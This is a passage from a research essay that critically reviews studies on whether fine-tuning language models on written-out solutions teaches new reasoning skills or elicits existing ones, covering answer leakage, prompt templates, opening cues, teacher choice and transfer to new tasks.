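Finding an answer is easier still when the text states it. In one printed example, the solution repeatedly gives the answer, 70. Hiding the correct answer wherever it appeared lowered GPT-OSS's score from 91.3% to 73.3%. Also shuffling the lines lowered it only slightly more, to 71.3%. The model could evidently work out many answers from the remaining numbers, even when they were out of order.

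This is consistent with the harm from training on shuffled steps, because a model reading a shuffled solution has all the intermediate results in front of it, while a model that has learned to write in shuffled order may have to state a result before working it out. Placing conclusions ahead of their derivations causes the same difficulty. For a similar reason, the shuffled rationales of Wadhwa and colleagues did much less harm after the answer than before it. Chen and colleagues trained no models and limit their claim to reading answers out of finished text.

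### Answers left in the text

When a written solution states its final answer, researchers can misjudge which of its steps matter. If they put errors into the last third of a solution and change its last line from "The answer is 8" to a different number, a model given that solution may answer wrongly only because it copied the number. Its wrong answer doesn't by itself show that the important reasoning takes place near the end.

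Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this on GSM8K. When the answer line was present, putting errors into the last third of the solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the reasoning, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Garcia also combined right and wrong steps with right and wrong answer lines, and measured how often the same model gave the correct answer.

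| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered far more than the steps, but the effect depends on the model. When the steps were right and the answer line was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B never gave the correct answer, while Qwen2.5-32B did so 94% of the time. This may be why the large models in the experiment by Chen and colleagues weren't affected by a false answer. GPT-OSS's score stayed at 91.3% when the researchers inserted "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer appeared.

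Garcia's figures come from models that read finished solutions, so they don't carry over directly to fine-tuning. But an answer left in the text could also distort some of the training experiments. In the long solution that Li, Cao and colleagues print as an example, the thoughts end with the final answer, 901, and the write-up then repeats it. If other solutions do the same, shuffling the thoughts will sometimes move the answer to the beginning, and replacing steps can insert the answer to a different problem. Part of the damage that Li, Cao and colleagues attribute to broken logic could then come from teaching the student to state an answer too early or to contradict itself. Removing the answer from the thoughts before shuffling them would test this.

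The problem is probably more serious for the solutions in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* whose final answers didn't match their reasoning. Training on these lowered the MATH-500 score to 48.4%, below the base model's 54.2%. But a student could learn from them to reason properly and then write down an unrelated number, which the test program would mark wrong, so the low score doesn't show how well the student reasoned. If Yang and colleagues made the incorrect answers by changing only the final number and leaving sound steps before it, the good result from training on those answers would be little evidence about learning from faulty reasoning.

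In the wrong solutions used by Yu, Liang and colleagues, the final answer normally follows from the mistaken steps before it, so the student isn't learning to ignore its own work. But this also means their experiment can't separate the effect of a wrong answer line from the effect of wrong steps. Researchers could separate them by fine-tuning a separate student on each of the four combinations in Garcia's table and testing all four on new problems. If wrong steps with right answer lines helped as much as sound solutions, the case that the content of the steps hardly matters would be much stronger.

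## Whether the skill was already in the base model

The ten solutions in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* probably brought out a skill that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Researchers can check this by giving the base model extra attempts, a different opening or a better prompt.

### Several attempts at each problem

The simplest method is to let the base model try each problem many times, with some randomness. If it is right with probability p on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is

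$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, chance of being right at least once in eight independent tries. A model that usually fails can therefore look very capable when someone picks out its best attempt.

A model's average score doesn't show whether it already has a skill that fine-tuning could elicit. A model that scores 20% on a test might solve every problem one time in five, and then eight tries per problem would raise its score to 83%. Or it might always solve the same fifth of the problems and never the others. Eight tries would then leave its score at 20%, and fine-tuning would have nothing to elicit on the problems it never solves.

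Li, Cao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with repeated sampling on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Before fine-tuning, they drew 128 answers per problem from each model and selected the best with an oracle, a program with access to the correct answers. After training on about 17,000 long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the models did about as well with one answer as they had with the best of 2 to 16. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight tries, and fine-tuning helped it only slightly.

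Elicitation would produce this pattern, since training can bring out little in a student with little hidden ability. But a stronger student might also learn new things more easily, so the pattern doesn't rule out that training taught the skill.

The same study also found that its student models learned almost as well when training left the original parameters alone and adjusted only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter. Trained on 7,000 solutions from QwQ, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 57.2% on OlympiadBench with the adapter and 57.3% with all its parameters trained. Earlier work had found adapters much worse at adding knowledge, so Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may not require much new knowledge.

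The oracle makes repeated sampling look more useful than it is, because someone with a hard problem has no such program and has to choose among the answers. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries is still far from solving it reliably. Random guessing on a four-option question succeeds at least once in eight tries 90% of the time, though lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a number. A majority vote needs no oracle, but it tends to fail if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time.

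Equal scores also don't show that the fine-tuned model and the best of 16 samples solved the same problems. It is hard to show that the base model can never solve a problem, because scores from repeated sampling were still rising at 128 attempts.

### Two tokens at the start of an answer

A base model can sometimes do much better on a single attempt if someone else writes the first words of its answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) noticed that half of Olmo-3-7B's correct answers on MATH-500 began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its wrong ones. When they supplied that break and the word "Okay" (two tokens in total), the model's accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Opening with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

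The search for these openings needed no correct answers. It started with 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, sampled 16 answers with each on 30 problems, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most.

Reinforcement learning raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65. To see how much else it changed, Wang, Dravid and colleagues had one version of the model write the opening and the other write the rest.

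| Who wrote the opening | Who continued | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

On this test, almost all of the gain came from the opening. Answers that began with "Okay" averaged 6,700 tokens instead of 4,800. But some other openings led to answers twice as long as these, with lower accuracy than when no opening was supplied. Without the opening, the base model could match the result it got with it by taking a majority vote over nine answers, which used 6.7 times as many tokens.

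This comparison concerns reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning on answers that all start the same way could easily have the same effect. In a related experiment, changing one matrix in the last layer made Olmo write the opening by itself, and this recovered much of the gain. Part of the benefit of a fine-tuning set may therefore come from the first few words of its answers.

Other openings produced text that only looked like reasoning. When Olmo's answer began with "Problem", accuracy was 6.3%. In one such answer, the model restated the task under that heading and wrote a "Fine-grained rationale" with a list of steps, but never calculated a result. The position of the cue also affected accuracy. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave about 70% accuracy, while inserting it at the start of a later paragraph gave 23% to 30%, lower than the 38% accuracy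 without the cue.

### Think duck duck goose

Late in its pretraining, Olmo was trained on nearly 149,000 written-out chains of thought, mostly from other models, and 83% of them began with "Okay". Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested whether this association explains why "Okay" helps the model with mathematics. They took the model from before this stage and trained it on 10 billion tokens of the same material, once unchanged and twice with edits.

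One edited version replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The other made the same change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy with each supplied opening.

| Training text | No supplied opening | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" becomes "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
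| "Question:" also becomes "Okay," | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

When asked to factor an expression, the model trained on the unchanged text continued from "Chicken" with a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited text wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. In the last version, the model continued from "Okay" with a new question instead of answering the one it was given.

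In the next experiment, Wang, Dravid and colleagues changed an instruction in the prompt, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the same 10 billion tokens. They then began the test prompt with either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose" and let the model write its own opening.

| Test and training text | "Think step by step" | "Think duck duck goose" |
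|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, unchanged text | 12.2% | 6.4% |
| MATH-500, edited text | 14.9% | 16.5% |
| GSM8K, unchanged text | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K, edited text | 16.0% | 18.8% |

After the edit, a phrase that describes no method worked about as well as one that does. This suggests that "step by step" helps at least partly because of the kind of text that appeared with it in training, and not only because of its meaning. The old phrase kept its effect, probably because it appeared often in earlier pretraining.

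The chicken experiment is the stronger evidence. Accuracy in it rose from almost nothing to well above the score without a supplied opening. The duck experiment lacks a comparison with another irrelevant phrase, so the edited model may simply have become less sensitive to the first line of its prompt. Accuracy without any supplied opening also rose after the chicken edits, but the study doesn't establish why.

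A heading could come to have the same effect. If "Analysis:" often came before careful solutions in a model's pretraining text, training the model to write "Analysis:" might bring out careful work, and a heading that usually came before short answers might suppress it. The effect would also depend on the surrounding tokens. In SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model, the edits that tied "Okay" to questions cut accuracy to 2.4% when the word followed a blank line, but accuracy was still 25.0% when it followed the tag that opened the model's reasoning in training. Such associations might help explain why headings helped in *Reformatted Alignment* and hurt in OpenMathInstruct-2, though nobody has tested this.

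Olmo had already trained on a great many written-out chains of reasoning, so if its skill was "already there", an earlier stage of training had taught it. The experiments therefore don't show that base models can reason without learning to from examples. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, which also gained little from fine-tuning on long solutions.

### Lost reasoning that returns

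Later training can hide a skill that earlier training brought out. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, studied this with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which can reason in a marked block before it answers. When Sheikh opened the block for it, the base model solved 94.7% of 221 problems from MATH-500, but it opened the block on its own in only 39% of its answers. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to other problems made it open the block every time, but hardly changed its accuracy when it reasoned, which stayed at about 95%.

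Sheikh trained one copy on 579 solutions, repeating each about eight times, and another on 4,480 solutions, using each once. Sheikh then trained both on everyday instructions for twenty updates at a high learning rate. With the block opened for them, the first copy fell from 95.4% to 59.3%, while the second stayed at 94.7%. Twenty updates on puzzles with bare answers lowered the first copy to 22.5%. A third copy, trained on the same 579 problems but with a new solution nearly every time a problem was repeated, lost almost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the texts rather than from having few problems.

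The lost accuracy came back quickly. After the training on instructions, five updates on new mathematical solutions closed 98% of the gap between the first two copies. Because those solutions might have retaught the model mathematics, Sheikh also ran a control using the base model's own reasoned replies to general chat prompts, which contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these replies closed 98% of the gap after the training on instructions and 97% after the training on puzzles.

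A model can hardly relearn competition mathematics from ordinary chat, so the ability must have survived, but it was hard to elicit by prompting. Adding "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early recovered 41% of the loss in one case and 6.5% in the other.

Sheikh calls the control data "format-only" but notes that the plan and check contain inferences as well as layout, so the result doesn't show that headings or numbering alone would have been enough. The training also changed only an adapter and left the original parameters unchanged. Full fine-tuning might do more lasting damage.

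Sheikh also tried to teach the model a new skill, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which the base model did correctly only 0.2% of the time. Training on many solutions once each raised this to 66.3%, while repeating a smaller set raised it only to 37.9%, although the two methods had worked equally well for the existing skill. This difference fits the idea that learning a new skill takes more varied examples than bringing out an existing one. The same twenty updates on instructions then removed the new skill from every copy of the model. However, this was only one artificial task, and the token limit may explain some of the base model's failures.

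### Base models that score too low

The gain from fine-tuning is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's, so it looks larger if the base model's score is too low. Base models are especially easy to underestimate. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented the same problems to two Qwen models in four ways, without any further training.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 |
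|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's template | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| The question alone | 61.8% | 69.0% |

DeepSeek-R1's template describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. With this template, the larger Qwen model solved none of the problems, although it solved more than two thirds of them when given only the question. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had pretrained these models on questions followed directly by answers. If so, the bare question was the format closest to that pretraining data.

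They then trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning with three of these prompts. With a suitable set of questions, its average score on five tests reached about 40% with each prompt. The model gained about 32 points with DeepSeek-R1's template, up from 7.9% before training, but only about 7 points with the bare question, up from 33.1%. Most of the larger gain therefore came from overcoming a bad prompt. With Qwen's template, training on easy grade-school problems nearly doubled the score on harder ones, which is also easier to explain as drawing out existing ability than as learning new mathematics.

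A base model can score low on a reasoning test for reasons other than poor reasoning. It has learned to continue text plausibly, so it may not try to answer the question at all. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, gives the example of a model that writes the wrong option, "C", then explains why C is wrong, as a textbook might. A program that reads only the "C" would record a failure of reasoning. The model may also solve the problem and then start another one, so a program that takes the last number in the text as the answer would grade the wrong number.

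The base model may also put the right answer where the grading program doesn't look. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this for models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions from other fields. In one case, the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model gives the same answer in a LaTeX box, which is how mathematical texts often mark a result. A program that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong.

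Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that reads an answer in either place. For four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain had come from the position of the answer. When language models read the responses instead, the figure was 77%. In a pair with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain came from answer position. The effect was also close to zero on MATH-500 and GSM8K when the program read only boxes, because both the base and the trained models nearly always boxed their answers there. Lyu shows that researchers can check how much answer position affects a comparison by rescoring stored answers, without retraining any models.

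The ten-example study seems to have had the kind of low baseline that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe. Yang and colleagues used Qwen's own evaluation toolkit and reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 54.2% on MATH-500 and 16.1% on OlympiadBench, close to the 50.6% and 16.6% that Liu, Chen and colleagues got with Qwen's template. When Liu, Chen and colleagues gave the model the question alone, it scored 69.0% and 34.7%. After training on ten examples, Yang and colleagues' model scored 81.2% and 38.8%.

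Leaving out the template could therefore account for about 15 of the 27 points gained on MATH-500, and about 19 of the 23 gained on OlympiadBench. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies may have differed in other settings. But it makes elicitation the most likely explanation for most of the gain, although something else may also have contributed on MATH-500.

### Ten examples in other models

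Yang and colleagues applied the same ten-example procedure to models of many sizes, always using solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests, with the developers' own fine-tuned version of each model for comparison.

| Base model | Before | After ten solutions | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 11.2% | 38.9% |
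| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.0% | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4% | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.6% | 56.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3% | 50.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 59.2% | 59.2% | 63.9% |

They conclude that small but capable models benefit most, that weak models can't use the examples, and that the strongest have little left to gain. The Qwen results up to 14 billion parameters fit this account, but the rest of the table supports it less well.

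Some of the models labeled "weak" were probably more capable than their baseline scores suggest. Llama-3.1-8B's baseline score on GSM8K was 5.5%, while the older LLaMA-2-13B scored 28.7% with worked examples in its prompt. The lower score looks more like a failure to answer in the expected way than an inability to do grade-school arithmetic. Training on ten solutions didn't fix this, so either the model needed more examples or these ones suited it badly.

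Qwen2.5-32B doesn't fit the claim about strong models. Its developers' version scored 16 points higher than the base model, but here the base model gained only four points, and its GSM8K score fell from 82.0% to 68.6%. Yang and colleagues trained the models above 7 billion parameters with adapters, to save memory, and trained all the parameters of the smaller ones. They report one low learning rate for all their runs, whereas Li, Cao and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for adapters than for full training. Qwen2.5-32B may hardly have changed, since its average stayed between 58.5% and 59.3% whichever of six teachers had written the ten solutions. But the adapter can't explain everything, because the 14-billion-parameter model gained almost ten points with one.

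### Teachers that suit the student

The choice of teacher made a large difference for smaller students. Each student in the next table trained on ten solutions from one teacher, all with correct answers, and took the same six tests.

| Teacher | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 57.3% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 52.2% | 13.7% |
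| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.1% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 32.2% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 30.4% | 11.5% |

The Qwen student improved most when trained on solutions from the fine-tuned version of itself. Training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, made it slightly worse than before. Yang and colleagues conclude that a teacher's compatibility with the student matters more than its strength, and suggest that R1's solutions are too long for a small model to learn from when it is trained on only ten of them.

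This would make sense if the ten solutions mainly elicit a skill the student already has. The student then has to learn which of its habits to use, and if the solutions are in an unfamiliar style, it also has to change how it writes. But the Llama student learned least from the fine-tuned version of itself and most from the larger Qwen model. Each result also seems to come from one set of ten solutions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

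*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes GRAPE, a method that uses the same idea to select training data. It prefers answers to which the student model already assigns a high probability. Training on an answer that the student would have generated anyway hardly changes the model, so this approach can bring out an existing skill but is of little use for teaching a new one.

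Liu, Yan and colleagues themselves recommend nearly the opposite. They took answers from distilled models and calculated the probability of each sentence under the teacher, the original student and the distilled model. If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 per token and the original student gives it 0.1, the sentence probably came from the teacher. If both give it 0.3 and the distilled model gives it 0.7, distillation has strengthened something the student might have written before it.

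These two kinds of sentence together made up more than 70% of the answers on average, on test questions in competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Teacher-like sentences were especially common near the beginning, where the model analyses the question and plans. Liu, Yan and colleagues chose training answers with more teacher-like sentences, and report that this improved several student models.

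Their figures suggest that distillation both adds new skills and elicits existing ones, although a sentence that is unlikely for the student may only be an unfamiliar wording of a step it could already take. They also found that in some smaller models, the sentences that training strengthened were more common in wrong answers than in right ones, so training had evidently brought out some unhelpful habits too.

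## Whether the gain carries over to new problems and new layouts

A fine-tuned model can do well on a test because the problems resemble its training problems, but this helps less as the test differs more from the training data. Some gains do carry over to somewhat different tests. Training on ReAlign's rewritten MATH solutions also improved results on GSM8K, and student models trained with hints did better on tests without hints.

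### Different numbers and wording

The smallest way to make a problem new is to change its names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues did this by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling in new values. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version. All the models they tested did worse when the numbers changed, though the strongest lost very little.

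GSM-Symbolic also added clauses that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five. Clauses like this cut accuracy by up to 65%.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. One kind of change left the original method usable, while the other kept similar wording but required a different method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the problems that needed a new method, and models sometimes applied the old method anyway. Part of the drop may be because the altered problems can be harder.

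Strong models solved most of the altered problems in both studies, which counts against the idea that they were only reproducing familiar solutions. But neither study trained a model on different layouts, so the results don't show what a model learns from any layout. Both studies also used models that are now long outdated.

### Competition problems from after training

New competitions provide problems that a model can't have seen. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 solve all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on all the solutions, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. Two of their tests, the 2025 AIME and the Harvard-MIT competition HMMT, took place in February 2025, after the release of both models.

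On a single attempt, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 50.0% on the AIME and from 1.9% to 34.6% on HMMT. The researchers gave the base model the question alone, which suited it best, so a poor prompt doesn't explain its low starting scores. A model that copied R1's phrases without solving more problems couldn't have made these gains, so the results are strong evidence against surface imitation.

It also gives some evidence against elicitation. With eight attempts at each problem, the base model solved only 27.9% of the AIME problems and 10.0% of the HMMT problems, well below what the fine-tuned model managed with one. However, the fine-tuned model wrote about 15,000 tokens per AIME problem and the base model about 1,100. With the same amount of text, the base model would have had about 14 attempts, which might have uncovered more existing skill. The comparison is also with a model that had no fine-tuning,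 so it can't separate the effect of R1's layout from that of its reasoning.

### Solutions that are easier to imitate

Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shows that a student can imitate one teacher more closely than another and still learn less from it. Li and colleagues trained four students on each teacher's correct solutions to the same problems. The table gives the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

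| Student | Trained on R1's solutions | Trained on gpt-oss's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |

The training loss fell to 0.2–0.3 on R1's solutions, but only to about 0.6 on gpt-oss's. A loss of 0.25 corresponds to a typical probability of 78% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.6 to 55%.

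The loss is an average over all tokens, so routine text can lower it even if the student gets no better at predicting the difficult parts. Suppose a student has a loss of 1.6 on hard tokens and 0.05 on easy ones. If 10% of the tokens are hard, the average is about 0.2, and if 30% are hard, it is about 0.5, although the student predicts hard tokens equally well in both cases. Li and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-8B. Its average loss on a sample of words that mark turns in the reasoning was 1.5 for R1 and 1.8 for gpt-oss, a much smaller relative gap than in the overall loss.

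Low loss would be weak evidence of reasoning even without this effect. During training, the student always continues from the teacher's text, which in these solutions leads to a correct answer. On a new problem, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. It may predict well where R1 would try another idea but be unable to come up with a good one.

R1 proposed new approaches more often than gpt-oss did. When a language model classified the steps in both teachers' solutions by purpose, it labeled 33.3% of R1's steps as proposals of a new approach, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss's. R1 also tended to make one proposal after another without working through any of them, and the student trained on its solutions picked up this habit. More training didn't close the gap in the students' scores, and neither did letting them write longer answers.

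To test whether the branching did harm, Li and colleagues filtered R1's solutions by how many steps contained words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the fewest such steps raised its 2025 AIME score from 54.0% to 59.1%, while training on the half with the most lowered it to 52.3%. The 5.1-point gain was the largest on that test. Most other filtered sets brought smaller gains, and a few scores fell slightly.

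Length doesn't explain the benefit, because removing the longest fifth of the solutions lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME score to 46.9%. But the filter removed problems along with their solutions, so the remaining problems may have been better for training. A cleaner test would keep every problem and compare training on more direct R1 solutions with training on more branching ones.

Both teachers wrote long, correct, step-by-step solutions, so the 21-point gap for Llama is evidence against the idea that any answers of this kind will bring out the same existing skill. The gap could come from teaching Llama new skills or from drawing out existing ones more effectively. In the main comparison, the teacher, content and length all changed along with the format, and even the filtering changed the content.

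### Matching effort to difficulty

In the study by Hu, Peng and colleagues, the reasoning length of R1's student models correlated less strongly with human solving times than the comparison models' did (0.34 against 0.53, with lengths and times both on logarithmic scales). Within each type of task, from arithmetic to everyday judgements about causes, the students' pattern of effort was also no closer to R1's than the comparison models' was.

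The study also proposes a "Linear Inflation Law", under which the students multiply their original length by about 2.44 regardless of difficulty. This can't be true of each individual problem, because multiplying every length by 2.44 would add the same constant to every logarithm and leave the correlation at 0.53. The 2.44 figure comes from averages of tokens per correct answer, which can't show how a model distributes tokens across individual problems.

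Distilled models also do appear to adjust their effort to larger differences in difficulty. The distilled model from Hu, Lu and colleagues averaged 4,239 tokens on MATH-500 problems and 15,034 on the 2025 AIME, about three and a half times as many. Its base model's answers were not quite twice as long on the AIME as on MATH-500.

The correlations are evidence that students don't adopt a teacher's whole way of reasoning, but they don't show that the accuracy gain comes from surface imitation. As in the other distillation studies, the students learned from R1's content, length and layout together.

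### Outside mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and tested it on other subjects. They trained one version on correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, including its long reasoning, and another on the same problems with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before training | After fine-tuning on solutions | After reinforcement learning |
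|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA, medicine | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA, questions about a text | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
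| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval, spotting false statements | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

After fine-tuning on solutions, the model did better on two of the four reasoning tests outside mathematics and worse on the other two. The average across the four rose from 30.2% to 45.3%, almost entirely because of the planning test. Without that test, the average rose only from 36.6% to 37.5%. Scores fell on all four tests that need little reasoning.

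Some of these changes probably reflect answer format more than ability. ACPBench normally asks yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the base model's 10.7% is worse than guessing, and the model was probably not answering in a form the test program could read. HaluEval normally asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. The fine-tuned model's 2.3% therefore suggests that it had stopped giving answers the program could read, not that it could no longer spot false statements.

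If so, part of what Huan and colleagues regard as forgetting is a layout carried over to tasks it didn't suit. The drop in IFEval scores fits this explanation, because many IFEval instructions concern the form of an answer, such as its length, and a model that has learned one way of answering may be worse at using another. Reinforcement learning, which supplies no text to copy, caused no such losses and changed the model's token probabilities much less.

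Huan and colleagues also trained a version on solutions that the same teacher wrote without long reasoning. It averaged only 32.3% on mathematics, but 45.2% on the other reasoning tests, almost the same as the version trained on long reasoning. The long reasoning thus helped a great deal in mathematics but hardly at all on the other tests. Both versions used the same teacher, but their training solutions differed in content and length as well as format.

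The same experiment shows a weakness in the study's "transferability index", which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the gain within it. The index was 68.6 for the version trained on long reasoning and 741.5 for the one trained without it. The second figure was higher because that version gained so little in mathematics that the small divisor inflated the index, not because more of its learning carried over.

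Hu, Lu and colleagues found more encouraging results. After they trained a model only on AIME solutions, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test that includes law and psychology, rose from 52.3% to 75.1%, and its GPQA score rose from 34.9% to 60.0%. These gains are evidence against surface imitation, but much of the improvement probably came from eliciting knowledge the model already had, because competition mathematics doesn't teach law. Other groups had trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, without R1's solutions, and their versions scored between 62.9% and 70.9% on MMLU-Pro.

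Both studies found higher scores on GPQA, the test they share. The worst results came from tasks that require short answers or answers in a particular form, and Hu, Lu and colleagues didn't test such tasks.

### Without the usual words

Restricting how a trained model writes directly tests how much it depends on a layout. Hu, Lu and colleagues stopped their fine-tuned model from using words it had picked up from R1, such as "wait", "perhaps", "but" and "alternatively". Its 2025 AIME score fell from 52.9% to 38.0%, and its MATH-500 score from 93.8% to 91.7%. (In the study's main results, the unrestricted model's AIME score is 50.0%, not 52.9%.) On all five tests, the restricted model kept at least two thirds of its gain over the base model.

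In one printed example, the model got around the ban by switching to Chinese whenever it questioned its work. This is further evidence against surface imitation, since the model had evidently learned more than a set of English words. The banned words still mattered, perhaps because they prompt the model to check its work or try something else. GPT-4o counted far fewer changes of approach and checks in the restricted answers, in some cases only about half as many. The ban did not change the training, but it discouraged checks and so altered the content of the answers as well as their wording.

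### Unfamiliar combinations and lengths

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* reaches a much more sceptical conclusion from an artificial task. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each question names the operations to apply, and the training answer shows the result of each one. The study trained small models from scratch and also fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on this task.

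LLaMA and Qwen were always right on the kind of questions they had trained on. When they had to combine familiar operations in a new way, LLaMA was right 8.5% of the time and Qwen 0.01%. After training only on questions with two operations, they almost never correctly answered questions with one or three. In one example, a model had to shift each letter of HUSP 13 places through the alphabet, then do it again, which gives HUSP. It got the first step right, with UHFC, but then moved the first letter to the end, as in all its training examples.

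These failures are evidence against reasoning transfer, but the training data allowed a shortcut. If every training question names the same two operations in the same order, a model can answer correctly while ignoring the names. Stronger evidence comes from other models trained on three of the four possible pairs, which still failed on the fourth. Adding a very small number of examples of a new combination, about 15 in every 100,000, fixed most of the failures. The study describes this as a patch, but it could also mean that the model already had most of what it needed.

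The study tests format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question, not the answer. Changing 5% of the tokens cut LLaMA's accuracy from 100% to 32.3%. But deleting a letter or an operation changes the problem itself, and changes to the other words had less effect. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how answers should be laid out.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke replied to the study's first version, which relied on a model with about 600,000 parameters. Goedecke argued that the model was too small, that the task is computation rather than reasoning because it never requires a choice between approaches, and that people also reason badly outside their field. The revised version uses larger models, so the objection about size no longer applies. The objection about the task still stands, and it matters here because long solutions teach a model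 to change its approach, which this task never requires.

Models can sometimes solve problems longer than those they trained on. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained by reinforcement learning on examples that needed at most four steps solved ones that needed up to eleven. Imitating solutions can also teach a rule that extends to longer problems, as Takanami and Pehlevan showed for gradient descent.

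### The same maps in different notations

Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, varied the layout of the training answers and tested how far the skill generalized. The model had to guide a player across a square map to treasure without falling into a hole. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 maps with three to six squares on each side, using several kinds of written reasoning. For the results in the table below, the questions gave the positions of the player, treasure and holes as coordinates.

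| Training answer | Familiar map sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps with distant treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Reasons for each move, in words | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates after each move | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Reasons and coordinates | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Steps of a search algorithm | 98% | 89% | 74% |

(In the last column, the treasure is at least six rows or columns away, further than on any training map.)

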